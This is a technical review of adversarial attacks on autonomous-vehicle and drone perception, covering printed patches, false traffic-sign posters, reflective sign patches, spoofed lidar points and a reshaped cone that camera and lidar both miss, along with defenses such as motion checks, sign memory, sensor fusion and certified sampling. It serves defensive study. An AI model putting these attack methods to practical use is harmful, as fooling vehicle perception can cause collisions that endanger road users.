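PercepGuard works best when the attacker's goal conflicts with the object's movement. If an attacker gets a car labeled as a pedestrian, the label doesn't fit the car's track, and changing the track as well is difficult. Man and colleagues altered the boxes of 181 tracks directly to see how large a change would fool the network. In over 87% of the tracks, the area shared by the altered and original boxes was half or less of the total area they covered.

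The umbrella attack involves no such conflict. The object really is a person and keeps the label "person". The drone regulates its distance by the size of the box, so the attacker only has to change that. If the drone starts at distance $d_0$, it ends up at

$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the umbrella's length divided by the person's and $r$ is the length of the false box divided by the umbrella's length in the image. With an umbrella as long as the person is tall and a false box half as long as the umbrella, the drone halves its distance. Nothing in this formula requires the box to have an odd shape or to jump around. A tall, narrow box that shrinks smoothly looks just like a person walking away, which PercepGuard's network has learned to accept.

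The extra requirements did little to weaken the attack. Xie and colleagues scored each pattern by the share of frames in which the false box was small enough and the tracker confident enough, averaged over stricter and looser criteria. The average score across the four trackers was 54% without any consistency requirement, 57% for the pattern adapted to PercepGuard and 48% for the one adapted to VOGUES. The slight rise for PercepGuard came mostly from one tracker. The score fell for VOGUES because the pattern also had to fool an object detector and imitate a human pose.

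Adding the drone's speed to the check might make the attack harder. In a test, a commercial drone flew toward the umbrella at five meters a second. If a box doesn't grow while the drone approaches that fast, the person would have to be running away at the same speed, which a check could flag as unlikely for someone who had been standing still. But an attacker who shrinks the box more slowly would only need to imitate a walking pace, so the check would slow the attack down without stopping it.

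### Overlapping cameras and votes over several frames

Many newer driving systems use a single network from camera to steering and don't output boxes or tracks, so PercepGuard can't check them. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that needs only the camera images. It compares the views from three overlapping cameras with one another and with the previous frame, taken 0.05 seconds earlier. Blur or interference in the images can disrupt the match between views or make the picture change too abruptly between frames.

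Sahu and colleagues tested attacks that blur the image with sound waves, disturb the camera's electronics or digitally insert ghost objects. These attacks lowered the driving scores of two systems by up to 99%, and the systems could fail even when only some frames were affected. AD² learns to recognize these particular attacks from examples, and the tests didn't include printed patches. A patch would probably be much harder for AD² to detect because it is a real object in the scene, so all the cameras that can see it record the same pattern, and it moves naturally from one frame to the next.

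Man and colleagues raise a similar objection to AdvIT, a 2019 method that checks whether consecutive video frames agree with the optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of the image. A patch designed to work in many images can stay effective from frame to frame without disturbing the flow.

A simpler defense is to take a vote across several frames for each decision, which removes brief errors. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, measured how long the errors last. They tested three vision-language driving models with patches on a simulated bus shelter and a billboard. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 74% to 76% of frames. Without a patch, they recommended inappropriate actions in 4% to 6% of frames. The failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average.

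A majority vote over five frames fails when three of them are wrong, so a run of six or more wrong frames easily defeats it. The frames in this test were half a second apart, so the failures lasted roughly three to four seconds. At 30 frames a second, a five-frame vote covers only about a sixth of a second.

Voting over more frames would take too long. To outvote seven wrong frames, the car would need at least eight correct ones, or 15 in all, which at this spacing takes seven seconds. In the crosswalk scene, the patch became visible about 30 meters away, and a car at 30 kilometers an hour covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. Even without an attack, voting delays the car's reaction to a pedestrian who steps into the road. Traffic signs raise a related problem, since a car must remember a sign after passing it.

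### Taking the motion from a separate sensor

PercepGuard's label and boxes come from the same camera, so one pattern can change both. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, avoids this shared weakness in a study of harbor defense against uncrewed boats disguised as ordinary traffic. A shore camera identifies the type of vessel, and radar measures its movement. The attacker can change how the boat looks but can't falsify the radar reading, so the boat has to move like the vessel it resembles.

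The defense uses records of real traffic to learn how each type of vessel usually moves. It then checks a boat's speed and its closing rate, or how quickly the boat approaches the protected site. The closing-rate check flagged 94% to 95% of boats that were labeled as recreational but headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. The speed check alone flagged only 12%, because many harmless motorboats are just as fast. A movement check appears to work much better when it measures the behavior that makes an object dangerous.

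An attacker can still stay below both limits, but under the closing-rate limit, an approach from six nautical miles away would take at least 31 minutes. However, a boat that turns toward the site late could leave the defenders only about a minute's warning.

The two checks together had a false alarm rate of 4.9% overall and 12.3% for recreational boats. Reifschneider simulated the attacks and used position reports broadcast by real ships in place of radar tracks, so radar noise could change these figures. Reifschneider also assumed that the software had already matched each radar track to the right boat in the camera image. Cars could apply the same principle with lidar or radar, provided the attacker can't spoof that sensor too.

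### From false alarms to stops per hour

A harbor guard can take a second look at a suspicious boat, but a car has to respond within seconds. How often it would respond for no reason depends on the false alarm rate, the number of objects in view and how often the software checks them:

$$\text{false alarms per hour} = q \times n \times w.$$

Here $q$ is the false alarm rate per window of frames, $n$ the number of objects and $w$ the number of windows per hour. At PercepGuard's 5% rate, a car that checks each object once a second would get 180 false alarms an hour with one object in view and 900 with five.

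These figures are probably too high, because errors on the same object tend to cluster. A pedestrian who moves oddly may cause one long alarm instead of ten separate ones. If each object stays in view for ten seconds and counts only once, five objects at a time produce 1,800 tracks and 90 false alarms an hour, so a car that stopped for each alarm would stop every 40 seconds on average.

The 0.7% rate from the drone tests is also too high. With one person in view and a new ten-frame window every third of a second, it would produce about 76 false alarms an hour. A car with five objects in view could have at most one error in 1.8 million one-second windows if it were to make only one unnecessary stop per 100 hours.

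The software could wait for three alarms in a row. This would reduce the 900 false alarms an hour to about two if errors were independent, but they aren't, since someone on an electric scooter may look wrong in every window. Waiting also adds two seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 28 meters.

An alarm therefore shouldn't trigger an emergency stop by itself. Sahu and colleagues suggest a warning or a safe halt, but an attacker who disguises a car as a pedestrian wants the vehicle to brake hard. Ignoring the object would be worse, because the alarm might be false and the object a real pedestrian. Man and colleagues recommend reporting the anomaly to the planner rather than making it ignore the object.

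The planner can then treat the object as real but its class as uncertain. The car would keep to a path that is safe whether the object is a car or a pedestrian, leave a larger gap and slow down gently while it checks other sensors. Whatever the label, it would brake hard only if the object is in its way and a collision is close. A drone can respond more easily, by hovering at its current distance. With VOGUES, it would often stop following people who open an umbrella, which is inconvenient but much less dangerous than a car braking on a highway.

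## Traffic signs that a car remembers

A truck can block the view of a speed-limit sign just before a car reaches it, so sign-recognition software can't rely on the latest camera frame alone. Many commercial cars appear to remember a detected sign until they have driven past it. Carmakers presumably added this memory for ordinary driving, but it also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one.

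The main evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Ningfei Wang, Alfred Chen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested published attacks on commercially available cars. They presented the study at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

### Thirty tests on four cars

The Irvine team tested four car models from top-selling brands in the US, using three attack designs from earlier papers. Attackers usually can't inspect a commercial car's software, so they design the sticker on a stand-in model, called a surrogate. The team tried 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car.

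The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 cases. In the other two, which both involved the same car's stop-sign recognition, it worked every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The overall rate describes none of the cars well, since three resisted every attack and the fourth's stop-sign recognition failed every time.

The team looked for a reason and found that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory for up to 60 seconds. They call this spatial memorization because the car discards the sign once it passes the sign's position. An object tracker, by contrast, drops an object after enough missed frames, so an attacker can still succeed after an early failure. With spatial memorization, one early detection defeats the attempt to hide the sign.

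### Why a false sign needs less luck

Suppose the software has $n$ chances to detect a sign during the approach, and an attack works at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$. To hide a real sign, the attack must work at every moment. To plant a false one, it has to work only once. If the moments are independent, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

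The table gives the results for ten moments with the same probability at each.

| Success at each moment | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign detected at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at any given moment thus fails about two out of three times a car approaches the sign. A pattern that passes for a sign only one time in five still gets into the car's memory on most approaches.

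Treating the frames as independent is a simplification. Successive frames show nearly the same picture in the same light, so a sticker that fools the software in one will probably fool it in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works in all ten moments or in none. Hiding a sign and planting a false one then each succeed 90% of the time, whether or not the car remembers signs. Real drives fall between independence and this extreme, because distance and viewing angle change as the car approaches the sign.

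The Irvine team introduced two measures of attack success that account for memory, SysHA for attacks that hide a sign and SysAA for those that make one appear. Measured this way, the success rate of one published hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another from 47.5% to 5.2%. A third result fell less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. The drops are about as large as they would be if an attack had to succeed at each of four to six independent moments, with its average success rate at each one. A camera takes many more frames than that during an approach, so treating each frame as an independent chance for the software to resist the attack would give much lower scores, all close to zero.

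An average over frames can also hide the distance at which an attack is weakest. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested reflective patches that disrupt sign recognition when headlights shine on them. They drove toward a stop sign at 25 kilometers an hour and recorded how often the patch fooled one research model in each five-meter interval. Between 25 and 50 meters away, it worked in 87% to 96% of frames, but the rate fell to 60.8% between 20 and 25 meters and 28.0% between 15 and 20.

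The attack's success rate averages 78% over the seven intervals. But it can hide the sign for the whole approach at most 28% of the time, because it must also succeed in the last interval, where its success rate is 28%. If success in each interval were independent of the others, the figure would be 11%.

### Fooling a model and fooling a car

Before anyone measured memory in commercial cars, research had shown that fooling a recognition model does not always cause a driving error. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that none of the existing stop-sign attacks had been tested on a complete driving system. In the paper's own simulator tests, the result depended on speed. At 10 miles an hour, an attack could hide the sign in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to delete it.

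A year later, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative attacks on a closed-loop system with tracking, planning and control. The best attacks worked more than 70% of the time against the vision model alone, but none made the car run a stop sign at the speeds common on roads with stop signs. The researchers then designed a new attack around the whole system, so these failures reflect the limits of the older attacks more than the safety of the car.

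A single detection of a false stop sign is enough to make a car stop only if it comes early. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that look like advertisements or graffiti but that software recognizes as traffic signs. In a driving simulator, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while posters from earlier attacks never did. The software recognized the earlier posters only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. Similarly, a car that first detects a real stop sign at 15 meters may store it correctly and still be unable to stop in time.

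A sign that a car detects early enough may need to appear only briefly. In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second and played it on a screen beside a test road. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. This shows that the software of that time didn't need a sign to stay visible for more than half a second. It doesn't prove that the car had a spatial memory, since the car may have reacted at once.

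A test that uses a real car may not test the car's own software. In *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a study of fluorescent ink on traffic signs, a Tesla carried the camera but a separate computer ran the recognition model, so the outdoor results count as model tests. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) calls for closed-loop tests on hardware.

### How much does memory explain?

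Spatial memory could explain the overall result of the Irvine measurement, but it doesn't explain the results for individual cars very well. If memory were the main protection, the car without one should have been the easiest to fool, but it resisted every attack. The only car whose stop-sign recognition failed did have a memory, and the attack hid the sign anyway.

A sticker that doesn't transfer from the surrogate to the car's own model would produce the same 28 failures. It would never fool the model during the approach, so the car would read the sign correctly with or without a memory. The two successes suggest that one of the cars used a stop-sign model similar enough to the surrogate for the sticker to work throughout the approach. Four cars are too few to distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would have to test the same car with its memory switched on and off, which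 requires the manufacturer's help.

Researchers in this field have long had to guess why a system misbehaves without seeing inside it. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers drove a car repeatedly past altered signs. Each time, the car's system read the original sign, read the attacker's sign, showed nothing, or froze for about a minute. The freeze recurred on later laps, but the researchers couldn't find out why without access to the software.

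This uncertainty affects how much credit the defense deserves. Mathematically, a memory must make hiding a sign harder whenever an attack works at some moments and fails at others, but it is unknown how often that happened in the 28 failed tests. An attacker who knew the car's model better could raise the success rate at every distance, which would weaken the protection.

### Later tests on commercial cars

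Tsuruoka and colleagues hid speed-limit signs from commercial cars, which the attacks in the Irvine measurement had failed to do. They drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note toward a 30 km/h sign, each 20 times with the reflective patch and 20 times without it. The patch reduced recognition from 95% to 40% in the Toyota and from 90% to 25% in the Nissan. In one case, the Toyota kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h.

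The cars approached from 50 meters away at only 5 kilometers an hour, which takes 36 seconds. At 30 frames a second, the software would have had over 1,000 chances to detect the sign. If those chances were independent, the patch would have needed to work in more than 99.9% of frames to reach these results. More likely, the outcomes were closely linked, because the material reflects the headlights straight back toward the car during the whole approach. The disturbance therefore stays much the same from one frame to the next, and a memory helps least against that kind of attack.

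Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that memory explains why the attack did better against research models than against commercial ones. Against research models, it succeeded in more than 93% of frames beyond 35 meters. The comparison is loose because the research figure counts single frames, the commercial figure counts whole approaches, and the signs were different. Tsuruoka and colleagues also describe the memory as lasting "a very short time", but the Irvine team measured 60 seconds.

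Their own defense puts one polarizing filter over the headlight and a second, turned by 90 degrees, over the camera. The reflective patch preserves the light's polarization, so the second filter blocks its reflection, while the ordinary sign surface scatters the light and remains visible. At a distance of 15 meters, the filters cut the attack's success from 100% to 0% in three of four combinations of sign and model, and to 25% in the fourth, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered signs. But the researchers hadn't optimized the patches against the filters, and an ordinary printed sticker would scatter light as the sign does, so the camera filter wouldn't block it. The headlight filter would also absorb roughly half of the headlight's output, which matters on a dark road.

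False signs have been even more successful. Ma and colleagues drove two commercial cars past their posters, which imitated a 5 km/h limit and a warning about children crossing, ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. After every run, the team moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign remembered from one run couldn't count as a success in the next.

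This agrees with Ningfei Wang's remark, in a statement by UC Irvine (2025), that memory makes a fake stop sign "much easier than we expected" to plant. But it isn't strong evidence that memory was responsible. In daylight, the false speed limit already fooled the research model in about 98% of frames, so a car without memory would probably have displayed it too. A better test would use a poster that fools the model less often. The false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames at night, and Ma and colleagues expect memory to raise this to 100% for a complete system. However, they tested the commercial cars on a sunny afternoon and without stop signs.

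Alfred Chen co-authored both later studies, and Ningfei Wang co-authored the one on posters. Confirmation from an unconnected group or a carmaker would therefore be stronger evidence than another test of the same kind.

### Waiting before storing a sign

Storing a sign only after several detections in a row keeps out most weak false signs, but it gives up much of the protection against hiding. In the earlier example with ten independent moments, if the software requires three consecutive detections, a false sign that works 20% of the time at each moment enters the memory in 5% of approaches instead of 89%. But a sticker that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment now succeeds in 99% of approaches instead of 35%, because it no longer has to prevent every detection. A strong false sign, with 90% success at each moment, still enters the memory in more than 99% of approaches.

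The same choice affects driving without an attack. If the software has a 1% chance of mistaking a billboard for a sign each time it checks, and it makes ten independent checks per approach, a car that stores every detection will store a false sign in almost 10% of approaches. Waiting for three detections nearly eliminates these errors, but the car will miss more signs that it can see only briefly.

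A designer could set the rule separately for each sign. Missing a real stop sign can cause a collision at an intersection, which is a reason to store it after one detection and slow down gently while the camera checks again. A sudden 5 km/h limit on a highway is more likely to be an error or an attack, and obeying it at once could cause a rear-end collision. In that case, the software can wait for more evidence, preferably from a source that the same poster can't influence.

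## Cameras, lidar and radar combined

Besides cameras, many cars detect obstacles on the road with lidar or with radar, which measures distance and speed using radio waves. A printed pattern has little effect on either. Engineers combine the readings from different sensors, a technique called sensor fusion, mainly to detect objects more accurately, but researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend it as a defense. How well it protects a car depends on at what stage the software combines the readings and what it does when they conflict.

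### Raw data, learned features or finished detections

Data-level fusion adds information from one sensor to the other's input, for example by attaching image features to each lidar point. In feature-level fusion, separate networks turn the camera image and the lidar points into learned features, and another network merges the features and detects objects. Decision-level fusion uses a separate detector for each sensor and merges the detectors' lists of objects.

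Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, merge finished detections using fixed rules. These rules are easy to inspect, and engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other. Most newer research models merge features instead, because this usually makes them more accurate.

Merging features also lets an error from one sensor spread. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, illustrate this with a tiny network in which every fused feature $c_i$ is a weighted sum of camera and lidar features. If a patch changes one camera feature by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes

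$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i,1}\Delta,$$

where $w_{i,1}$ is the weight of that camera feature. The lidar features are still correct, but every fused feature with a nonzero weight is now wrong. With decision-level fusion, the same patch corrupts only the camera's list of objects. The lidar's list stays intact, and the car is safe if its rules make use of it.

### Voting rules

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 5% of obstacles and report a false obstacle in 1% of checks of a clear road. If their errors are independent, a car that accepts a report from either sensor misses $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of obstacles, but its false report rate rises to $1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$. Requiring reports from both sensors lowers the false report rate to $0.01^2 = 0.01\%$ but raises the share of missed obstacles to $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$.

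The table adds a vote among three such sensors and shows what happens when an attacker fully controls one of them.

| Rule | Misses, no attack | False reports, no attack | Misses when one sensor is blind to the obstacle | False reports when one sensor shows a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 100% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 1.99% |

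Treating an obstacle as real when either of two sensors reports it works well against an attacker who hides the obstacle from one sensor, but it lets anyone who can make one sensor detect a false obstacle stop the car. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this, but an attacker can then hide a real obstacle by fooling just one of them. With only two sensors, no rule can determine which is right when they disagree. Adding a third sensor can resolve the disagreement, although the car then misses almost one in ten obstacles during the attack.

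These figures also depend on independence. If each detector misses a share $p$ of obstacles and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each detector misses an object with probability $p = 5\%$, a correlation of only 0.2 between their misses raises the chance that both miss it from 0.25% to 1.2%. Fog or an unusually shaped object could create such a correlation without any attacker. An attacker can create a much stronger one by searching for an object that both detectors miss.

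### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, built an object whose shape defeats both camera and lidar detection. Changing an object's shape alters both the lidar points and the camera image, whereas a sticker changes only its color, which lidar barely registers. The team assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the car's detectors and used an optimization program to make small changes to the surface of an ordinary object until neither detector found it.

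The researchers tested two lidar detectors from Apollo with two camera detectors, one from Apollo and one from Autoware, in all four combinations. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. They digitally added each object to 100 recorded street scenes, seven meters ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. The detectors found the normal version of each object every time.

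The attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so even a car that accepts a report from either detector would have missed it. It succeeded in every scene with the cone or the bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car. The attack moved points on the surface by about 3.4 centimeters on average. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary wear is unlikely to have the same effect.

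The altered cone also remained hidden in more than 95% of tests at distances from 5 to 35 meters. A toy car designed to fool one pair of detectors still worked about 75% of the time against another pair. Using a different model from the one the attacker studied therefore helps somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

The physical evidence is more limited. The team drove a car with a lidar around a full-size printed cube. The detector found the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal cube. The team then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors together on a model road with a cone about 15 centimeters high, instead of driving toward a full-size altered cone. At 20 positions, the sensors together detected the normal cone 19 times and the altered one twice.

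In a simulator, the team had Apollo drive toward the cone at 30 kilometers an hour. It stopped in all 100 runs with the normal cone and hit the altered one in all 100 runs. According to the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the fusion rules had no detections to combine.

Cao and colleagues also tried several defenses. Of four ways to simplify the sensor data, smoothing worked best, but the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Retraining the camera detector on altered benches lowered the attack's success rate to 69% and did not reduce detection of normal benches. A quick form of adversarial training lowered the rate only to 95%. The objects in the smoothing tests were not designed to get past smoothing, and adaptive attackers have defeated all four simplification methods in other settings.

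The team suggests adding cameras or lidars at different positions, since an object may be harder to hide from several angles at once. Radar might also help, but changing an object's shape can alter its radar reflections too. The team did not test either idea.

### Newer fused detectors and patches aimed only at the camera

The 2021 tests didn't cover detectors that merge features. Cheng and colleagues attacked six newer fused detectors. Five merge features, and one adds image features to lidar points. They added a pattern to the camera image and left the lidar data unchanged.

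These models gain little from their cameras. On a standard set of street recordings, the detector DeepInteraction reached a mean average precision (average precision averaged over object classes) of 0.692 with lidar alone and 0.699 with both sensors. Adding cameras raised the scores of two other models, both named BEVFusion, from 0.649 to 0.679 and from 0.576 to 0.664. A designer might therefore expect a camera failure to do little harm.

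Correct lidar data only slightly weakened a simulated patch attack on six models that combined cameras and lidar. With a one-meter square patch on the back of a vehicle, the models' average confidence in detecting that vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and all six ended below 0.3, the minimum for a valid detection. A camera-only model's confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095. A detector using only lidar wouldn't have registered the pattern.

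A 2 by 2.5 meter patch on the road, seven meters in front of a stationary car, affected six models very differently. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one BEVFusion model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other, but hardly changed in the remaining four. In the first model, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242. The often-quoted drop to 0.353 describes one model in one street scene. In a separate test of distance, the effect almost disappeared when the patch was ten meters away.

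Cheng and colleagues trace the difference to the network that processes the images. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which combines information from across the whole image, while most of the others use ResNet, whose early layers process small areas of the image. When they retrained one BEVFusion model with ResNet, its sensitivity shifted from the whole scene toward the objects. This change needs no extra sensor and probably protects against patches on the road. It doesn't help against patches on the object itself, which worked against every model.

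For a physical test, the team printed the road patch and photographed three people standing near it. The model's average confidence in detecting them fell from 0.672 to 0.217. But the camera was a phone on a tripod, and the lidar data came from an older recording of a similar scene. The attack also requires full knowledge of the model, and the team didn't test it on a complete driving system.

### False lidar points in line with a real car

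An attacker who controls only the lidar faces the opposite problem, because the camera may show an empty road where the lidar reports a car. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much this protects a fused detector. They simulated an attacker who inserts up to 200 false lidar points without knowing the model. (The pulses that produce such points, and ways to reject them, are the subject of the next section.)

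When the attacker placed the points without accounting for the camera, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fused detectors. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore protects well against an attacker who ignores the second sensor.

The same team then designed an attack that accounts for the camera. A single camera captures a car's direction but can't directly measure its distance. The box around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a widening corridor, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and continues past the car. False lidar points anywhere in this corridor line up with a real car in the image, so they seem consistent with it. The fused detector may then report a car at the wrong distance. In one example, 20 false points outweighed 238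 genuine ones.

The team ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven detectors, using recorded driving data. For real cars 15 to 60 meters away, the attacker could create a false detection in nearly every case, though the rate dipped for one fused model. At 35 meters, the attacker could also hide about half of the real cars from every detector except EPNet. A car counted as vulnerable if at least one of many attack settings worked, so these figures overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

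Some defenses against false lidar points don't help here, and one, CARLO, can make matters worse. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many lidar points seem to lie behind it, since a solid car should block the laser. An attacker can make CARLO reject a real car by placing false points behind it. In the simulations, this worked for more than 40% of cars 50 meters away.

A size check might catch part of the attack. If the false points move a car from 25 to 32 meters away, the car would have to be 28% wider to fill the same box in the image. A 1.8-meter-wide car would then measure 2.3 meters, which few cars do. But with a shift of only two meters, it would measure just over 1.9 meters, which is plausible. Radar offers a more direct test because it measures distance independently, provided the software gives its reading enough weight.

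### What happens when radar is the second sensor

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance for each part of the image.

The team applied eight kinds of camera disturbance to recorded data. Three were blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral), four imitated motion blur (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational), and one imitated an extra lens in front of the camera. Three radar attacks gave points the wrong distance, removed points or added ghost points. The team attacked only one sensor at a time.

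The table shows how performance changed under five of these attacks, each at its strongest setting. It gives the change in mean average precision for object detection and the change in average error for distance estimation. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, so its camera entries are ranges.

| Model | Vertical motion blur | Extra lens | Radar distances off by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% ghost points added |
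|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, precision | −25% | −26% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN, precision | −25% | −23% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA, error | +116% to +175% | +71% to +111% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave, error | +412% | +280% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN, error | +333% | +76% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the object detectors as comparatively robust to radar attacks, but the same results show that these models make little use of their radar. If a detector's precision drops by only 3% when it loses 70% of its radar points, the radar can't make up for much when the camera fails. The models first look for objects in the image and then discard radar points that don't fit, which filters out ghosts but also removes evidence of anything the camera missed.

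The two object detectors' losses level off at about a quarter of their precision under nearly every strong camera attack, probably because the team altered only the front camera's images, while the recordings come from a car with six cameras. Once the front view is useless, more blur changes nothing, and most of the remaining precision probably comes from the other five cameras. The loss straight ahead, where detection matters most, may therefore be much larger than the average.

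The study also included no patches, so it provides little evidence about them. Its radar errors were random and were not optimized to agree with the camera, as the frustum attack's lidar spoofing is. A careful attacker might do more damage through the radar than these errors did.

To make better use of radar, Zhou and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the sensors disagree. If the camera puts an object at distance $d_c$ and the radar at $d_r$, with typical errors $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the disagreement is

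$$e = \frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. If the camera estimates 30 meters with a typical error of three, and the radar 22 meters with an error of one, $e$ is 2. The software would then give less weight to the sensor that seems unreliable, or switch to the other one entirely.

The formula doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The team suggests comparing both sensors with a prediction from earlier frames, but hasn't built or tested this defense. An attacker who introduces the error gradually could also corrupt the prediction.

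### Tests outside the simulator

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on driving perception published from 2019 to 2025. Only 15 included real-world tests, and fewer covered different kinds of weather. The review counts seven studies of fused systems, including those of the 2021 cone, the camera patches and the frustum attack.

None of these real-world experiments attacked a moving car that was fusing live camera and lidar data, so how often the attacks would cause a crash remains unknown. The cone test used a real car, but it carried only a lidar. The patch test combined new photographs with old lidar data. Hallyburton and colleagues used actual laser equipment to move false points behind a real car, but the lidar under attack stood still.

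The evidence for fusion as a defense is no better. According to Khan and colleagues, 16 of the 48 papers propose defenses that involve several sensors, often without testing whether they would stop the attack being studied. The researchers say such testing is difficult because closed test tracks and instrumented cars are expensive, carmakers keep their fusion software secret, and common simulators don't model laser or radio attacks realistically.

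Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack that puts a false pedestrian at the same position in the camera image and the lidar data. They edited recorded data directly, so the experiment tests how the fusion software handles matching false evidence, but not whether anyone could produce that evidence on a road. Sunlight and the infrared filters in car cameras, for example, would make it much harder to get the false pedestrian into the camera image.

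### Guarantees for several sensors at once

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extends certified defenses to models with several inputs. It assumes an attacker who knows the whole model and can change up to $r_1$ of the $n_1$ pixels in a camera image and $r_2$ of the $n_2$ pixels in a depth image from a lidar.

The defense draws a small random sample of pixels from each image, $k_1$ from the camera and $k_2$ from the lidar, and runs the model on this sample alone. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. The chance that a sample contains no altered pixel is

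$$q = \frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}} \cdot \frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}.$$

Samples without altered pixels give the same labels as before the attack. The attacker can therefore take at most a share $1-q$ of the votes from the leading label and add at most $1-q$ to the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the result can't change if the shares of the two labels, $p_A$ and $p_B$, satisfy

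$$p_A - p_B \ge 2(1-q).$$

Suppose each image has 100,000 pixels, the attacker changes 100 in each, and the defense samples 100 from each. Then $q$ is about 0.82, and the top label must lead by 36 percentage points, which is achievable when the model is confident.

A patch is a much harder case. If it covers 1% of both images, $q$ drops to about 0.13 and the required lead is over 170 points, but no lead can exceed 100. $q$ therefore has to be at least one half, which for a 1% patch limits the samples to about 68 pixels from both images combined. The altered traffic cone at seven meters would take up roughly 1% of a camera image.

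These small samples are the main reason accuracy drops, because the model has to recognize the scene from scattered pixels even when nobody is attacking. Larger samples make recognition easier, but the proof then covers only smaller attacks. The designer can set the sample size for each sensor separately, for example by taking fewer pixels from the camera if patches are the main concern.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on marking the road surface in images and on recognizing emotions from video and sound. On both tasks it gave better guarantees than randomized ablation, an older method designed for a single input. The road task is relevant to driving, but certifying the label of each pixel is still far from certifying that the system will detect an obstacle. The method must also run the model many times per image, and because it estimates the vote shares by sampling, its guarantee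 holds only at a chosen confidence level.

*COMMIT* (2024) adds random noise to the inputs of fused object detectors to prove that they still find an object when it is turned or shifted within set limits. The proof covers a car standing at an unusual angle, but not a patch with arbitrary colors or a cone with a reshaped surface. The noise also makes clean camera and lidar data harder to interpret.

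### Hardware, calibration and unnecessary braking

Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $65 for each camera in a Tesla, and lidar and radar cost more. A two-out-of-three vote requires all three sensors to cover the same area and each to have a detector that works well by itself. The models in the radar study don't meet the second requirement because they use radar to assist the camera.

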